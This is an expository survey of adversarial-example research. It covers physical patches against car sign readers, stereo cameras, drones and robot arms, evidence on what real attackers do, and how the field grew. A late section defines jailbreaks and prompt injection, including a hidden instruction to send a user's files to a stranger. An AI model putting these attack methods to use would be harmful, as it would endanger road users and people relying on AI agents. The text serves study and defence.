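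Attackers use expectation over transformation to make a pattern work from many positions. Anish Athalye, Logan Engstrom and others introduced this method for physical objects in 2017, and it later defeated randomised defences. It averages over simulated views with random rotation, distance, brightness and camera noise, so a pattern that works from only one angle scores poorly on average. For a solid object, the attacker renders a 3D model and changes its surface colours. Newer attacks simulate more of the scene. *One Patch, Many Policies* (2026), which targets robots, models perspective and the way nearer objects hide part of the patch, so that the patch looks consistent from two cameras.

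### The turtle, the toaster and the stop sign

The best-known result of the 2017 work is a 3D-printed turtle that Inception-v3, an ImageNet network, classified as a rifle. Athalye's group photographed it 100 times from different viewpoints. The network labelled it a rifle in 82 photographs, gave it another wrong label in 16 and labelled it a turtle in two. A baseball designed to be classified as an espresso was less reliable, with 59 photographs labelled "espresso", 31 labelled something else and 10 labelled correctly.

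Also in 2017, Tom Brown and colleagues designed a sticker that works in scenes the attacker has never seen. They optimised it over random photographs, positions, sizes and rotations, much like a universal perturbation, but confined the change to a small patch. In their demonstration, a network classified a banana on a table as "banana" with 97% confidence, and as "toaster" with 99% confidence once the printed sticker was beside it. The demonstration used a single scene, and in their digital tests success depended heavily on how much of the picture the patch covered.

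Kevin Eykholt and colleagues put a few black and white stickers on a real stop sign to fool an image classifier. The classifier read the sign as "Speed Limit 45" in every photograph from stationary tests at various distances and angles, and in 84.8% of the frames sampled from a video shot from a moving car. But the researchers had trained the classifier themselves, knew its weights and gave it pictures already cropped to the sign. A car's system first has to find the sign in the street, and its weights are a trade secret.

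### Road signs and commercial cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful physical attack on a commercial classifier, the sign reader in a production car. The attack used altered speed-limit signs and required no access to the car's software. A result from one car is weak evidence about the rest of the market. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested four cars, all 2023 or 2024 models from leading brands in the United States. An agreement with the manufacturers keeps the exact models secret, but the four are among five named candidates, including the Tesla Model 3 and the Toyota Camry.

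The team tried to hide stop signs and 25 mph signs from the cars. They rebuilt three published attacks whose inventors had not released the code. They computed each attack on two public detectors and relied on it to work on the cars too. One car read both kinds of sign and the others read only one kind, which made five pairs of car and sign. With two versions of each attack, one from each detector, there were ten tests per attack.

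| Attack | Transfer success in the original paper | Tests in which it worked on a car |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 (2018), a later attack by Eykholt's group | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB (2019) | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE (2022) | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |

Both successful attacks targeted stop-sign recognition in the same car, and both worked in all three runs. The other 28 tests failed in all three runs. FTE, which had the best published record and had reportedly fooled an unnamed commercial car, failed in every test.

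Each test had only three runs. Wang and colleagues point out that many more would have taken so long that the light would have changed. At 95% confidence, three failures in a row are compatible with a true success rate as high as 63%, so failure in any one test is weak evidence. The overall pattern is much stronger evidence, because 28 tests failed in the same way. The tests also covered only sunny afternoons on the roof of a car park, at its 5 mph speed limit.

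### Sign memory

While investigating the failures, the team noticed that some cars store the signs they detect. They showed a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars displayed the sign correctly in every trial and cleared or applied it only when they passed its location. Ordinary object tracking typically drops a hidden object within about three seconds.

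With this kind of memory, one clear look at a sign is enough for the car to register it. Suppose the car gets m chances to recognise a sign, and an attack succeeds on each chance with probability f, independently of the others. An attack that hides the sign must succeed every time, which has probability fᵐ. An attack that makes the car see a sign that isn't there needs only one success, and the probability of at least one is 1 − (1 − f)ᵐ. If f is 0.5 and the car gets five chances, the first attack works about 3% of the time and the second about 97%.

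Wang and colleagues used these formulas to re-score the attacks. They printed the signs, filmed them outdoors, and tested each attack on the detector it was computed for. The estimates in the last column average over ordinary driving speeds and memory times of up to a second.

| Attack | Average success at hiding the sign, 0–30 m | Success in its weakest 5-metre stretch | Estimated success against a car with memory |
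|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 10.0% | 6.6% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 56.6% | 45.1% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 3.1% | 5.2% |

RP2 hid the sign almost perfectly beyond 20 metres, but the car would probably have recognised it closer up. Estimated success rates are much higher for fake signs. SIB's fake-sign attack reaches 87.6% with full knowledge of the detector and averages 64.2% when transferred to six others, compared with 12.4% for its transferred hiding attack. Memory helps fake-sign attacks, but there is less evidence for them from real vehicles because the four cars were never tested with fake signs.

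Memory cannot explain all the failed attacks. The car without it resisted every attack on its stop-sign reader, while the car that remembers stop signs was fooled by two attacks. The formulas also assume that successive looks at a sign are independent, but the all-or-nothing results suggest they are not. A pattern that fools a camera at one moment is probably more likely than average to fool it a moment later. The low speed may also have helped the cars. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres at 5 mph but less than 4 seconds at 30 mph, which leaves far fewer chances to recognise a sign.

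### Stripes and stereo cameras

Stereo cameras judge distance by comparing two pictures taken from slightly different positions. A nearby object shifts more between the pictures than a distant one, and the software converts that shift, called the disparity, into a distance:

distance = focal length × gap between the cameras / disparity.

The software measures the disparity by matching each part of the left-hand picture to the most similar part of the right-hand one. *DepthVanish* (2025) explains why repeated patterns interfere with this. If a pattern repeats every s pixels, a match that is off by any multiple of s looks as good as the true one.

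*Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) describes a spacing of 0.3 metres between cameras as typical of self-driving systems. With that spacing and a focal length of 1,000 pixels, an object 10 metres away has a disparity of 30 pixels. If the object carries stripes that repeat every 10 pixels, disparities of 20 and 40 pixels match equally well, which correspond to distances of 15 and 7.5 metres.

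*Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026), a University of Florida announcement from September, describes tests by Sara Rampazzi's group and two Japanese universities. The paper reporting them was accepted for the November meeting of ACM CCS, a leading security conference. The researchers projected a simple checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. The self-driving system behind it judged part of the vehicle to be closer than it was, by enough to trigger automatic braking. Several sensors, conventional algorithms and neural networks had the same weakness. The announcement shows that the effect exists, but it gives no error rates, so it does not show how often a car on the road would brake unnecessarily.

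The size and design of the pattern also affect whether an attack works. According to the Florida group, a small pattern in the right place can be enough, but *DepthVanish* found that just repeating a pattern inside a small patch had almost no effect. The software estimated the distance to a patch 7 metres away as 7.1 metres. The paper therefore optimised the structure of the gaps between the repeated elements. *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025) covers a whole object with a computed texture that makes it blend into the background in the depth map. The texture caused a full self-driving software stack to miss obstacles and plan faulty paths.

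Rampazzi stresses that a striped fence can have the same effect without any attacker. The weakness therefore concerns both safety engineers and security engineers, who work under separate standards in the car industry. Her group modified conventional algorithms to recognise repeated patterns and avoid choosing the wrong match. They also modified the neural networks to respond differently to such patterns, rather than simply training them on more striped pictures. They tested both remedies in simulation and on a real vehicle.

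### Drones and robot arms

A commercial product can be easier to fool than the sign readers were. DroneXL (2026) reports that computer scientists at the University of California, Irvine, printed a computed pattern on an umbrella that made three consumer drones fly directly towards whoever held it. The drones, the DJI Mini 4 Pro, the DJI Neo and the HoverAir X1, follow people by camera, and the researchers did not jam them or tamper with their software. heise online's *FlyTrap disables autonomous targeting drones with an umbrella* adds that someone could then capture a drone or make it crash, and that police and border guards use similar tracking systems.

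Newer robots use a vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. An adversarial patch in the camera's view can disrupt a whole sequence of movements. In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026), the attacker sees only the beginning of a robot's run and has partial access to the model, including signals that link words in the instruction to regions of the image. The researchers tested two tasks on a real robot, running each task 50 times with the attack and 50 times without it.

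| Task | Success without the attack | Success under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Put a bottle into a pot | 72% | 12% |
| Move a toy tiger from one bowl to another | 58% | 8% |

Drops of 60 and 50 percentage points are far too large to be chance at this number of trials. But any unfamiliar object in view might confuse such a robot, and this comparison does not include a harmless patch. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) includes one in its tests of the OpenVLA model on a standard set of tasks. The harmless patch raised the robot's failure rate from 23.5% to 39.5%, while a patch optimised without access to the model raised it to 86.0% in the simulated setting and 79.3% in the physical one.

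The same paper includes a simple demonstration on a real robot arm putting a slice of bread into a basket. The arm stopped when the researchers placed the printed patch in view, resumed when they removed it and stopped again when they put it back.

### Perturbed images and vision-language models

A vision-language model that describes pictures has no fixed list of classes, so an attacker can aim for a whole sentence. The attack lowers

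−log p(w₁ | x + δ) − log p(w₂ | w₁, x + δ) − …,

where w₁, w₂ and so on are the words of the caption the attacker wants. Every term has a gradient with respect to the pixels, so PGD works much as it does on a classifier. In 2023 Christian Schlarmann and Matthias Hein used changes too small to notice to make an open model, OpenFlamingo, give false captions. They pointed out that the victim could be an honest user who asks about a picture from a website and receives false information or a link to a malicious page.

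*Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* tested how altered pictures affect models' answers to questions, rather than their captions. It used an untargeted PGD attack on two open-weight models, LLaVA-1.5 and Llama 3.2 Vision, and both became less accurate. Llama 3.2 Vision was less accurate than LLaVA-1.5 on clean pictures but lost less accuracy under attack, especially at larger attack budgets, so ordinary test scores would not have shown which model was more robust. Both models are well behind the best of 2026. The attacks also had full access to the models' weights, and the developers of the leading closed models do not release theirs.

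### What real attackers do

Researchers carried out nearly all of these attacks. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed published "real-world" cases, most of them from a list kept by the research organisation MITRE. One of its categories covers academics who attacked production systems without malice, where it is unclear who else would want to attack them. The umbrella does not fit that description well, because somebody followed by a drone has an obvious motive. Drivers may have one too. Carscoops' *A Legal Plate Sticker That Fools Police AI Cameras* (2025) describes a number-plate sticker that drivers could be jailed for using in Florida.

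In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) looked for evidence of attacks by criminals. Their searches of a public database of more than 1,600 AI failures returned two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". They then examined data from a security company whose image classifiers detect phishing pages, which imitate the login pages of well-known firms. In July 2022 the detector marked 9,174 pages as uncertain. Two of the researchers had to look through about 4,600 of these to find 100 that might be adversarial examples.

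The tricks on those 100 pages were simple. The phishers had changed the style of the company's name on 25, blurred the logo on 23 and cropped images on 20. Some had left out the logo or the name. Apruzzese and colleagues found nothing to suggest that the attackers had used gradients, although they concede that only the attacker could say for certain how a page was made.

The study's sample contains only pages the detector was uncertain about. PGD tends to produce confident wrong answers, so a phishing page made with it might have passed as harmless without reaching an analyst. The study is therefore good evidence that phishers use simple tricks and that these sometimes work, but weaker evidence that nobody uses gradients.

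Many of the altered pages are adversarial examples in the broad sense, because a person would still recognise the firm being imitated. The alterations were not computed, but computation may not be the main expense of an attack. In a discussion quoted by Apruzzese and colleagues, Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, argued that the expensive part is building a tool that produces varied attacks without an obvious common trace.

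A deployed system can also make adversarial inputs harder to compute. Facebook's defence against spam has four layers, which check for automated behaviour, suspicious accounts, unusual activity and finally forbidden content. The deep networks that researchers usually attack are used mostly in the last layer. A blocked spammer generally can't tell which layer was responsible. Many black-box attacks also need hundreds of quick queries, which the first layer is designed to detect.

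The number of queries is a poor measure of the effort an attack takes. In a 2021 competition to get ten phishing pages past seven detectors, the winners used 320 queries and the third-placed entrant used 608. But the winners were two professionals who made their last submission on day 42, while the third-placed entrant worked alone and finished on day 12.

*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) still finds gradient attacks impractical against network intrusion detectors, because outsiders have neither the model's weights nor a way to query it, and the features of network traffic depend on one another too closely to change freely. The paper repeats Apruzzese and colleagues' statement that there is no concrete evidence of a real intruder using gradients.

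### The case for worst-case tests

Defenders of worst-case testing reply that security should not depend on attackers lacking knowledge or making little effort. Apruzzese and colleagues concede that nobody can rule out a more capable attacker in future. An attacker may also be able to find the same weakness without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) models an opponent who makes random changes to a file and keeps the best, and treats this as the same attack with a less efficient search. On this view, a gradient attack in the laboratory indicates how much a patient attacker might achieve by trial and error.

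This reply is most convincing for systems that attackers can probe for as long as they like, such as a drone or a malware scanner that anyone can buy. It is less convincing for a phishing filter that attackers evade by cropping a logo. Adversarial training against tiny pixel changes would probably not stop them, and it could make the filter wrong more often on ordinary pages.

Worst-case tests can also expose dangers that arise without an attacker, such as the depth errors a striped fence causes in stereo cameras, but only if the tests include the right kind of change. Stripes alter the picture far more than an L∞ budget of 8/255 allows, so a depth network could pass every test at that budget and still make a car brake for a fence. Rampazzi's group found the problem by examining how stereo matching works, and from that they also learned what to repair.

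## How the research field grew

Researchers were studying attacks on machine learning well before deep networks became popular. Biggio and Roli object to histories of the field that begin in 2014. They point to a 2007 workshop at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and to a workshop on AI and security that reached its tenth edition in 2017. They also counted more than 150 papers on the subject posted to the preprint server arXiv in the previous two years.

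Goodfellow (2018) suggested in a set of slides that most researchers took no interest in adversarial examples until about 2013 because classifiers made so many ordinary mistakes that one caused on purpose was unremarkable. Once classifiers began to match people on several standard tests, it became surprising that an invisible change to an input could fool them. This explanation fits the date of the first papers on adversarial examples in deep networks, but most of the field's growth came years later.

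### From one paper a day to eight

The best-known count comes from Nicholas Carlini's list of all arXiv papers on adversarial examples. The list had over 1,000 papers according to his reading guide for newcomers (Carlini, 2018), last updated in November 2019. The summary of a talk he gave at around the same time gives the growth rate as more than one paper a day. The list held 13,697 entries when he stopped updating it in September 2025, according to *New pages*, an announcement by a Waseda University research group that now maintains a continuation. The group had listed another 2,806 papers by 1 September 2026.

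*Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* gives an intermediate figure of over 3,000 papers between the same researchers' first survey, in 2018, and their second, in 2021. Dividing each count by the number of days it covers gives a rough rate of growth.

| Period | Papers | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| 2016–2017 | over 150 | 0.2 |
| Early 2018 to mid-2021 | over 3,000 | over 2 |
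| November 2019 to September 2025 | up to 12,700 | about 6 |
| September 2025 to August 2026 | 2,806 | 8 |

The periods overlap and the counting methods differ, so only the general trend is reliable. The monthly count did not clearly grow over the latest year. The Waseda group listed an average of about 240 papers a month for the earlier months, then 295 for June 2026, 220 for July and 226 for August.

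Growth has also levelled off in at least one part of the field. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025) reviewed 53 publications from 46 venues on attacks against models that use tables of data, such as loan applications. The number of publications per year rose steadily from 2018 to 2021 and then began to stabilise. With so few publications, a few more or less in any year could change the trend.

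### How the lists choose papers

The two lists add up to 16,503 papers, but their selection methods differ. Carlini called his list "unfiltered", in contrast to the short selection he recommended to beginners. The Waseda group uses a classifier, trained on Carlini's entries, that scores each new paper by its words, giving more weight to words that are rare in other papers. The group's list includes papers that score at least 40%.

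On papers held back from training, the classifier achieved an AUC of 0.998, meaning that a random paper from Carlini's list would outscore a random unrelated one 99.8% of the time. It can still admit many unrelated papers, because they are far more common. For example, if 100 out of 6,000 new papers are about adversarial examples, and the classifier finds all 100 but wrongly admits 1% of the other 5,900, the resulting list has 159 papers, and 59 of them, more than a third, are unrelated.

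The real list contains some unrelated papers. One August entry is about a mathematical game in which players divide their forces between several contests, and one July entry is about overloading the networks that deliver web pages. The count also depends on the cut-off, since raising it from 40% to 50% would remove 55 of the 226 August papers.

Even a perfect count of papers would not measure progress. To build AutoAdvExBench, a test of whether language models can break defences against adversarial examples, Carlini and colleagues searched 612,495 arXiv papers from a ten-year period. They used a simple classifier to find just over 10,000 that might concern adversarial examples, then used GPT-4o to pick out 1,652 that might propose a defence. They checked these by hand and chose 211 that had public code and differed enough from one another to be worth testing separately, but got only 46 of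 them to run.

Most of the failures came from outdated software or missing instructions, so they do not show that the published results were wrong. But other researchers cannot easily check or build on a defence that no longer runs. Carlini and colleagues also left out most of the dozens of variants of adversarial training, since an attack on one would probably work on the others. These variants may therefore amount to a single idea. A network from 2024 still led the main CIFAR-10 leaderboard in April 2026, although researchers had published thousands of papers in between.

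### The smaller literature on hardware faults

The literature on hardware faults looks much smaller. *Resilience of Deep Learning applications*, a review by Bolchini, Cassano and Miele (2023, later updated), covers 220 articles published between January 2019 and March 2024. Carlini's list is 62 times as long, but this ratio is a poor measure of the relative size of the two fields.

Carlini's list covers more than a decade of preprints of any quality, while the review by Bolchini and colleagues covers about five years of mostly published work. The team searched two databases of journals and conferences and got 2,165 results. Many of these were about using deep learning to diagnose faults in something else, such as power lines. After removing such papers and adding others from reference lists, the team read 242. They then dropped papers that were short, weak, or replaced by a fuller version,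 which left 220, and reported on 84 of them.

The review does not cover adversarial attacks, which it assigns to security. It also excludes some work that is clearly about hardware faults. It leaves out papers on faults that affect only weights in memory normally protected by error-correcting codes, which probably rules out much of the research on flipped weight bits. Methods that depend on a particular type of network, such as vision transformers, are excluded too.

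Strict screening can make any research field look small. *It Is All About Data* (2023), a review of how training data affects adversarial robustness, screened 4,279 papers and kept 71. A fair comparison with research on hardware faults would need the same databases, dates and screening rules for both subjects, plus a rule for papers that belong to both. One such paper is Dangarikar and Merkel's study, which tests adversarially trained networks with simulated hardware faults. The Waseda classifier gave it a score of 99%.

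Adversarial research is almost certainly the larger field, though nobody can say by how much. Liu and colleagues wrote in 2022 that researchers had worked intensively on adversarial and natural noise but had generally overlooked hardware faults. *A Systematic Review of Robustness in Deep Learning for Computer Vision* (2021), which covers natural disturbances such as blur and bad weather, offers indirect support. It kept 53 papers, and nearly half of those it excluded were adversarial studies, even though its search terms included no words about adversaries.

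### Explanations for the difference

The cost of equipment may explain why few people test real chips for faults, but not why so few simulate faults. Testing a chip in a beam of radiation takes special equipment, whereas anyone with a computer, a public network and a public set of images can compute an adversarial example. But researchers can simulate hardware faults in ordinary software. Most of the studies that Bolchini and colleagues reviewed inject faults or errors on purpose, and some do so without reference to any particular chip. Setting random weights to zero in an MNIST network takes no more computing power than running PGD on it.

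Shared benchmarks are a more convincing explanation for the field's growth. A researcher with a new defence can test it on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255 and compare the result with hundreds of others. RobustBench made this easier from 2020, but Carlini's list had already passed 1,000 papers by then, so the leaderboard cannot have started the growth. The common budgets are older than RobustBench. In 2016, Carlini and Wagner published an attack that worked with all the usual norms. Carlini later wrote that several earlier papers had never defined what counted as a small change, and he thinks the attack helped make those norms standard.

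Hardware-fault research has no standard measure equivalent to adversarial robustness research's accuracy under perturbations of up to 8/255. To classify the 76 technical papers in their selection, Bolchini and colleagues needed six levels of detail, from the physical device to the whole application, as well as several kinds of processor and four models of what a fault does. A result for stuck cells in one accelerator is hard to compare with a result for random bit flips in another.

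The cycle of broken defences might also have driven growth, though mainly by adding defence papers. Each break leaves room for a new defence, and *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) reported that other researchers had quickly shown most proposed defences to be wrongly or incompletely tested. Breaking a defence seldom produces a paper of its own because, as Carlini and colleagues explain, researchers do not usually count breaking a single defence as a contribution. Published attacks therefore tend to break eight, ten or thirteen at once. The 1,652 possible defences were only about a sixth of the 10,000 papers, which limits how much of the growth the cycle can explain.

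New targets probably account for much of the rest of the growth. Youqian Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, argues that an attack paper can be publishable if it applies a known technique to a new system, and that every newly released model is a new system to attack. A defence, by contrast, has to work against many attacks without making the model much worse. The summer 2026 entries on the Waseda list include attacks on handwriting recognition, traffic forecasting and quantum classifiers.

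To test whether attack papers outnumber defence papers, Zhang classified the papers cited in 16 reviews of AI security and privacy. He found 644 on attacks and 518 on defences, a ratio of 1.24. The ratio was 2.1 at security venues and 1.12 at AI venues. Both counts began to grow noticeably around 2016 and fell after 2022, though Zhang attributes the fall to the time it takes for new papers to appear in reviews.

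Zhang's overall ratio of attack to defence papers depends heavily on which reviews he chose. One review of black-box attacks cited 34 attack papers for every defence paper, while reviews of defensive methods cited more defences. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* directly counted over 400 papers from six leading conferences and found that about 74% of those at machine-learning conferences were about defences, compared with 40% at computer-vision conferences. Zhang also found that vision conferences favour attacks. His evidence for an overall surplus of attacks is weaker, and even a 24% surplus would explain little of the field's growth from a few papers a week to eight a day.

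### Language models, agents and robots

The research has also shifted from image classifiers to large language models, as Rando, Zhang and colleagues describe in a 2025 position paper. The paper appeared at a leading conference in 2026 under the new title *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*. Two kinds of attack dominate the new work. A jailbreak is text that gets a model to produce content its developer has tried to prevent. A prompt injection hides instructions in something the model reads, such as a web page or an email.

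The August 2026 entries on the Waseda list show how far the shift has gone and why the list may understate it. Only one of the 50 highest-scoring titles mentions agents (models that carry out tasks by using software), compared with 15 of the 50 lowest-scoring titles. Some of those 15 are about attacks on agents that browse the web, write code or operate a phone.

The classifier was trained on papers written before September 2025, when agents were a newer subject, so it may give low scores to relevant work that uses new vocabulary. Some papers just below the cut-off probably belong on the list. Or the low scores may be right, because many of the attacks in these papers are not adversarial examples in the narrow sense. For example, a hidden instruction to send someone's files to a stranger is a malicious external fault, but it is not a slight change to an input with a known correct label.

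At least eight of the August titles concern robots or the vision-language-action models that control them. In one study, researchers try to hijack robots with written instructions on a piece of paper. The Waseda group also keeps a separate list of papers on the security of vehicles, drones and robots, which goes back to 2013. Work on ordinary classifiers continues, and the highest-scoring July paper is about another iterative attack designed to produce any wrong answer.

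The field's methods do not transfer easily to language models. Pixels can change by tiny amounts, so an attacker can follow a gradient, but a word can only be replaced by another word. Rando and colleagues report that human experts still find stronger attacks on language models than automatic searches do, whereas automatic searches were better against image classifiers. Testers also often use a second language model to judge whether an answer is harmful. A defence that filters answers with a similar model can score almost perfectly by blocking what the judge would flag, while missing the attacks that the judge misses.

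Comparisons over time are also harder. A CIFAR-10 network from 2017 still produces the same outputs today, but companies may update a model without announcing it, so an attack that fails in March may have worked on the version available in January.

### Whether small perturbations are the right problem

Some researchers had doubts about the original problem long before language models became the field's main focus. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Justin Gilmer and others examined the security threats that papers on small perturbations gave as their motivation. They found hardly any convincing cases in which a real attacker would need an altered input to be almost indistinguishable from a particular original. Someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can cover it or knock it over. An attacker who can submit any picture can look for an unaltered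 one that the model already misclassifies.

They concluded that researchers who claim to improve security should study what attackers can actually do, and that those interested in small perturbations for other reasons should say so. Later evidence from Apruzzese and colleagues supports the first point. They found phishers blurring and cropping logos, with no sign that any had used gradients.

Researchers usually defend the small-perturbation problem as a test case. Rando and colleagues call robustness within a small norm necessary but not sufficient for general robustness. An attacker who may make any change that leaves a picture recognisable can also make tiny changes, so a model that fails against those cannot be robust to the whole set. The limit on perturbation size also lets researchers compare methods on equal terms. Nobody has found a comparable limit for jailbreaks, because a harmful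 answer is unacceptable whatever the attacker typed. On this view, the fact that such a simple problem remains unsolved after a decade is a bad sign for the harder ones.

The argument is sound for an attacker who controls every pixel, but it does not apply to attackers who never make such small changes. The condition is also not strictly necessary when the perturbation budget is too large, as it was for the CIFAR-10 images that Bartoldson's team judged invalid. Small perturbations are therefore a good way to compare defences and study how networks work, but a poor basis for estimating how often a particular product will fail.

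### Official guidance and law

Governments have adopted much of the field's vocabulary. NIST's 2025 taxonomy of adversarial machine learning, which is voluntary guidance, uses the term "evasion" for attacks with adversarial examples and lists them alongside poisoning and privacy attacks. A separate part on generative models covers prompt injection. Japan's AI Safety Institute published a similar overview in March 2025. The second edition, *Known Attacks and Their Impacts on AI Systems* (2026), warns that abnormal outputs in automated driving can cause accidents.

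The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, makes protection against adversarial examples a legal duty for "high-risk" systems. Article 15 sets out this duty, which covers systems such as those that screen job applicants or act as safety components in certain products. The original text applied it to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 and to those built into regulated products from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest.

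Article 15 covers faults and attacks in separate paragraphs, much as dependability engineers would. One paragraph requires systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and suggests redundancy and backup plans. The next requires resilience against outsiders who exploit a system's vulnerabilities, and names adversarial examples. The separation makes technical sense because running identical copies of a network does not help against adversarial images.

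The Act requires, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks. It does not specify a perturbation budget, a test or a minimum robust accuracy. To comply, a developer would have to show why the chosen tests suit the attacks the system is likely to face, not just quote a leaderboard score.
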